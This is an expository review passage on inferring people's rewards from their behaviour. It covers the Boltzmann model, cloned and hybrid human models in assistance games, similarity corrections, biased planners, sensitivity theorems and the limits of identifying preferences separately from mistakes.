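Inferring a person's reward from their actions requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most current algorithms assume either optimal behaviour or one of two noisy versions of it, including the Boltzmann model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that when a robot helps a person whose goal it doesn't know, what it learns from one action depends on the entire policy it assumes the person follows, including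 what the person would have done if they had wanted something else.

It may seem that a researcher could avoid strong assumptions by keeping the Boltzmann model and fitting a very flexible reward, such as a large neural network. But suppose the reward can take any value for each action in each situation. Then for any recorded policy π, the researcher can set

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

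If the reward is $r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the exponential rule gives $\exp(\beta\, r(s,a)) = \pi(a \mid s)$, so the model reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly, including its errors. Lerner makes the same point about trajectories, noting that for any distribution over them, some cost function produces it. The fitted "reward" is therefore the cloned policy in another form. It ranks standing still as the best action wherever players mostly stood still, and it gives no guidance about situations that nobody recorded.

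Laidlaw and Dragan warn that a high-capacity reward model amounts to imitation and loses the advantages of the Boltzmann model. Restricting the reward makes it informative, for example by allowing only a short list of possible goals or a few weights on features the researcher chose. These restrictions can also be wrong, but without them researchers can't tell a preference from a mistake in the data.

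### A learned model with known goals

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested learned human models in assistance games, where a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows. The person had a target house to build in Minecraft, and the assistant had to work out which house it was, from more than $10^{400}$ possibilities, while helping to build it.

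Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning on the reward alone, and one of these, which used an algorithm called PPO, approximated the Boltzmann model. Three were trained by behaviour cloning on different parts of a set of 18 building sessions by five people. The other three were hybrids called piKL, which start from a cloned policy and search ahead for actions that also earn reward. The BPD was not among the eight. The table gives results for four of the eight models, with prediction scores for people building alone.

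| Human model | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (approximately Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero (reward only) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the PPO model typically assigned a probability of about 1 in 200,000 to the action a person took, and the best cloned model assigned it about 15%. But the cloned model built much more slowly than people, probably because its small errors accumulated. The hybrid predicted actions slightly less well than the cloned model but built at a pace much closer to people's. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested it with the others, the hybrids produced the best assistants overall and the two reward-only models produced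 the worst.

They also built an assistant that relied on action prediction alone. They removed the target house from 10,000 simulated sessions, trained a network to predict the builder's next action, and let it act when it was confident. It built 2.3% of the house, and the simulated builder needed 240 actions, compared with 245 when working alone. The main assistant predicted which block belonged in each location and used those predictions to plan. It built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions to 179.

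In a study with 16 human participants, the main assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. Participants were impressed that the main assistant often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

This is reward inference with a largely data-driven human model, and it works because the recordings included the players' goals. The players saw their target house as a transparent blueprint, so the cloned policies could learn how actions depend on the goal, and the assistant could then infer goals from actions. The researchers also fixed the form of the reward, at one point for each correct change and minus one for each wrong change, so only the target house was unknown. Outside such a task, recordings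 of people's actions don't include their goals.

### How other recent assistants handle goals

Other assistants correct a person's joystick commands directly, without inferring a goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) contrasts these with systems that use large pretrained models to guess the intended task. One system that guesses, CASPER, uses the operator's recent commands to infer which object they want to handle and how, and takes over once their intent is confirmed. In the building task in *MindZero* (2026), an assistant can't help much if it infers the goal late, but it can set the person back if it commits early to a wrong one.

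The Boltzmann model is still used when there are few possible goals. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses it to predict where a pedestrian is heading. The method updates its estimates of the destination and β as the person walks, and allows both to change over time, so the robot can become less sure of its predictions when someone moves unexpectedly.

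In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep the Boltzmann model for a harder problem, learning how much a person cares about each aspect of a task. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer it around a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The method detects which aspects the demonstrations neglected and discards what they seemed to show about those aspects. It then asks the person to choose between movements that differ in those aspects, and explains what to pay attention to when answering. In effect, it gives each aspect its own β, which can be zero. In a user study, both the targeted questions and the explanations significantly improved the recovered reward. The method handles inattention, one kind of systematic error, by collecting new evidence about the reward. Better predictions of the person's next careless demonstration would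 not provide that evidence.

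## Recovering an unknown reward: simulations and proofs

A robot can check its prediction of a person's next action against what the person does, but it can't check an inferred reward this way, because nobody can observe what a real person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain why asking people doesn't solve this. To test whether a method can infer volunteers' stated rewards from their behaviour, researchers would first have to decide how far to trust the statements, and a wrong assumption about the volunteers' biases at that stage would go unnoticed. Researchers also can't isolate one bias by telling a volunteer to be short-sighted but otherwise unbiased.

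Most studies of reward inference therefore simulate a person with a known reward and a known bias. These simulations show what would happen if people had that bias, but not whether they do.

### What four days on route A are worth

Modeling habit changes what a robot infers from repeated choices. As before, the robot initially considers it equally likely that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, each day the person chooses A multiplies by $e$ the odds that A is better, so after four days of A the odds are about 55 to 1.

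Now suppose the commuter chose a route once, on the first day, by the same noisy rule, and then kept to it. The first day still multiplies the odds by $e$, but the later days add no evidence because the commuter would have repeated the first choice whichever route was better. The odds that the commuter prefers route A therefore stay at 2.7 to 1, or 73%, however many days the robot observes. If commuters do behave this way, 27% of those on route A prefer B, yet after four days a robot that uses the Boltzmann model assigns a 98% probability to each of them preferring A.

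The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) also allows for people who sometimes switch routes. With its parameter α at 0.2, and β set so that the first day again gives odds of $e$ to 1, four days on route A give odds of 3.7 to 1. The odds never exceed 4.2 to 1, however many days the person takes A.

This caution depends on how the researcher sets β. If the robot scores the commuter's one-off choice by its total reward over four days and leaves β at 1, the odds are already 55 to 1 after the first day on A.

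More days on the same route add no evidence about the reward, but a new decision would. If the commuter moved house and again picked the longer of two walks, the odds would grow by another factor of $e$. Until then, a robot that models habit is less certain, but it still considers A more likely.

### Counting similar routes once

The designers of the similarity correction LESS tested it on both prediction and inference. Bobu and colleagues divide each trajectory's exponential weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories surround it:

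$$P(\tau) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{\int s(\tau, \tau')\, d\tau'}$$

The similarity $s(\tau, \tau')$ is highest when two trajectories have the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. Three nearly identical trajectories therefore together have roughly the probability that one would have alone.

Bobu and colleagues tested predictions without knowing anyone's reward. They first showed 40 people a grid with one route to the left of an obstacle and an equally long one to the right. The share who chose left, 47.5%, measures the relative appeal of the two sides, whatever people's reasons. Another 37 people saw the same grid with two more routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did.

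Bobu and colleagues report that this differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. But their test treats the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. A test that allows for uncertainty in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 against the Boltzmann model, so the result is suggestive at best.

"LESS is More" tests inference with simulated people who teach a robot whether to stay near two objects or keep away from them. When the simulated people followed LESS, a robot that assumed LESS gave the true reward a higher probability than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the robot that assumed it did better. This is roughly what theory predicts, since Bayes' rule works best on average with the model that generated the data. The evidence for using LESS to infer real people's rewards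 therefore still comes from the 37 volunteers.

The simulation shows how a mismatch causes errors. The Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration with many near-copies and too much from one with few. In one example, it gave almost no weight to two demonstrations from a crowded region and became confident in a single reward. That reward was correct, but Bobu and colleagues note that the same mechanism could equally have made the robot confident in a wrong one.

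Finally, 12 people guided a real robot arm that carried a coffee mug, for instance keeping it away from a laptop. An arm has too many possible movements to list, so the robot compares each demonstration with a random sample of them, and the reward it infers can depend on the sample. Bobu and colleagues measured how much the inferred rewards varied across samples. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model for single demonstrations when the samples contained 100 movements or fewer, and the difference disappeared with larger samples. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent, at least with small samples.

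But consistency isn't accuracy. A robot that ignored every demonstration and kept its initial beliefs would be perfectly consistent.

### When the robot assumes the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues compared robots whose assumptions about a person's bias were right, roughly right or wrong. Their simulated people plan with altered versions of the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation s in terms of the situations s′ that might follow:

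$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Each bias changes one part of the equation. Optimists overestimate the probabilities of good outcomes. Short-sighted people use a lower γ or look only a few steps ahead. People with "prospect bias" distort rewards much as cumulative prospect theory (CPT) describes, but judge probabilities correctly. Boltzmann people replace the maximum with a noisy choice.

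When the robot wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model, it sometimes gave the true reward a lower probability than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. In one grid example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The robot becomes wrongly confident that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one, whereas it would have stayed uncertain if it had ignored the person.

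The robot didn't need a perfect model of the person to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong severity still worked much better than assuming the Boltzmann model. So did modeling a person who looked only a few steps ahead as one who discounted the future heavily. But the robot does have to know that the person is short-sighted rather than, say, pessimistic.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can be better evidence of the reward than rational behaviour if the robot knows the bias exactly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so the robot learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and merged normally otherwise.

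A second inference method recovered the three-step driver's reward weights almost exactly, and a five-step driver's less accurately. However, more accurate weights don't always produce better behaviour. Planning with the weights recovered from the three-step driver earned a normalised return of 0.94, compared with 0.98 for those recovered from the five-step driver.

In random environments, every bias except prospect bias had some severity at which it was more informative than rational behaviour. Robots still have reason to model distorted values, since wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model can make their reward estimates much worse. But even a robot that knew the exact value curve learned no more from people with prospect bias than from rational people, and the experiments on risky choices show that the curve is hard to estimate.

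In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a robot observing a person who is still learning a task. The robot knows only that the person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. They prove that the robot can learn which action is best, but has no general guarantee of learning how much better it is than the others. If the person instead settles into Boltzmann behaviour with a known β, they keep making mistakes, and the rate of those mistakes reveals the gaps between rewards. A robot that waits until someone is an expert can therefore lack the evidence it needs to estimate those gaps.

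### Keeping the Boltzmann model and adjusting β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue for a simpler approach that keeps the Boltzmann model but fits β to each kind of feedback instead of leaving it at 1. The person first acts on rewards that the robot knows. The robot finds the β that best explains this behavior, then uses it to infer an unknown reward.

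In simulations of people giving demonstrations, this reduced the loss from acting on the inferred reward when those people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It made no difference when they were optimists. A robot that knew the true bias often did much better still.

When in doubt, Ghosal and colleagues recommend setting β too low rather than too high. If a person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β. If the person does err, the probability of that error under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β grows, so a high β moves the robot's estimate away from the true reward, while a low β only weakens the robot's conclusion. In the commuter example, four days on A do not count as evidence for B at any positive β.

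In one of their simulations, the Boltzmann model could match a severely short-sighted person's behaviour almost perfectly, with a KL divergence near zero. It could do so with many different rewards, so the good fit did little to help the robot infer the true one.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons for five rewards that the researchers assigned. Each time, the robot fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, where the researchers had deliberately made the controls slippery. It made little difference with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Assigning the rewards let the researchers check the robot's inferences, but this method assumes that people make the same errors when pursuing a researcher's goal as when pursuing their own. Ghosal and colleagues warn against treating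 all human behaviour as Boltzmann behaviour.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and β falls as this estimate rises. The main test used questions with known right answers and simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained this way answered 67.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before any training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β.

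This gain is large, but it depends on how well the judge detects bias. For types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. Where the judge was little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. The judge adds information about correct answers that the comparisons lack. That is reasonable for probability puzzles, but there is no comparable correct answer to whether someone should enjoy a longer walk.

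### How far a small modelling error can mislead

No model of human choice will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model lets a robot infer a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about a robot that picks the reward under which the observed actions are most probable.

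The discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any finite set of observations, a person could behave arbitrarily close to the model, measured by KL divergence, but have a true reward far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

Hong and colleagues construct this person by starting from the assumed model and making the person overvalue intervals around the observed actions, but only under the true reward. The intervals are so narrow that they barely affect the KL divergence, but they contain every action the robot sees. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

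The encouraging theorem assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters θ, is a single hill that curves downward at a rate of at least c. This property is called strong log-concavity. If θ* is the true reward, θ̃ the inferred one, π* the person's policy and π̃ the assumed model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

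With unlimited data, the robot picks the reward with the lowest average surprise, meaning the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the person's actions. No model can push this below the entropy of the person's own behaviour, and at the true reward the assumed model exceeds that entropy by exactly the KL divergence. The surprise at the true reward is therefore above the minimum by at most the KL divergence. Since surprise rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the reward the robot picks, the squared distance between that reward and the true one is at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

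The theorem only sets an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove Hong and colleagues' conclusion that refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. Halving the KL divergence halves the limit, but if the actual error was already well below the limit, it could still rise.

The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose the commuter prefers B by 1 but takes A every day, and the robot considers every preference from 1 in favour of B to 1 in favour of A. With β = 1, c is about 0.2 and the KL divergence is 1.3, so the theorem allows an error of up to 3.7, even though the candidate preferences differ by at most 2. The theorem guarantees that the robot gets the direction right only if the commuter takes A on fewer than about 48% of days, and then counting the days would be enough to reveal the preference.

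Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is best when a reward parameter is low or high, but not in between.

Their experiments are more reassuring. In simulations with short-sighted people, people with false beliefs about how their actions work, and people still learning, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The reward to be inferred was the pad's position, which the researchers already knew.

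Hong and colleagues trained a behaviour cloning model on the pooled recordings and treated it as the true person. They then mixed increasing amounts of it into a near-optimal model, and the reward error fell as the mixture approached the clone. The test uses realistic errors, but each step moved the model directly toward the true one, which researchers don't know when they refine a model of real people.

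*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a model can predict choices well but infer the wrong reward, even when the person is less contrived. Suppose an evaluator compares answers A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0, but notices some differences more easily than others. A beats B 52.5% of the time, A beats C 52.5% of the time, and B beats C 62% of the time, so the better answer wins most of the time in every pair. But the Boltzmann model, fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, ranks B above A because B's larger margin over C raises B's score. The model's predictions are still within about four percentage points of the actual rate for every pair.

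### Separating a want from a mistake

Both theorems by Hong and colleagues assume that the true reward is identifiable, so that a robot with a perfect model of the person could recover it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studies the case where the robot knows neither the reward nor the person's biases. It describes a person as a reward plus a planner, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy, and shows that many different reward-planner pairs produce the same policy.

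The commuter who always takes A might like long walks and plan perfectly, prefer short walks and reliably pick the worst option, or have no preference and follow a fixed rule.

Observing a person in more environments can't reveal whether they are maximising a reward or minimising its opposite, because both planners behave identically in every environment. Some of the usual ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, can be resolved by observing enough different environments. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares this problem to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can change the odds between them. That is harmless for someone who only wants predictions, but it matters for a robot that has to act on one of the rewards.

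Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't identify their reward either. With a few extra lines, a programmer can turn a short program for the person's policy into a reward and a perfect planner, or into the opposite reward and a planner that always picks the worst option. Both explanations are therefore always close to the shortest possible, while an accurate account of the person's wants and biases may be much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. For example, it could assume that a choice people regret after careful thought was a mistake.

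The problem also affects the pairwise comparisons that developers use to train language models. Xing proves that any set of rewards can explain any pattern of choices if attention and default tendencies can vary freely between pairs. Data other than choices, such as response times, can help a little. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, response times gave some information about the size of the difference, while single choices gave almost none. But this was a perceptual task with right answers, and slow responses could have other causes when people judge what they want.

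In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases and rewards together from demonstrations. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner across many grid-world tasks, assuming that the person plans the same way in all of them. To separate the planner from the reward, they also had to assume either that the robot knew the rewards for some tasks or that the person was close to optimal.

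Shah and colleagues used simulated demonstrators and got mixed results. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network that approximates one. Better networks might reduce that loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for the extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, robots will need some built-in knowledge of human biases alongside what they learn from data.
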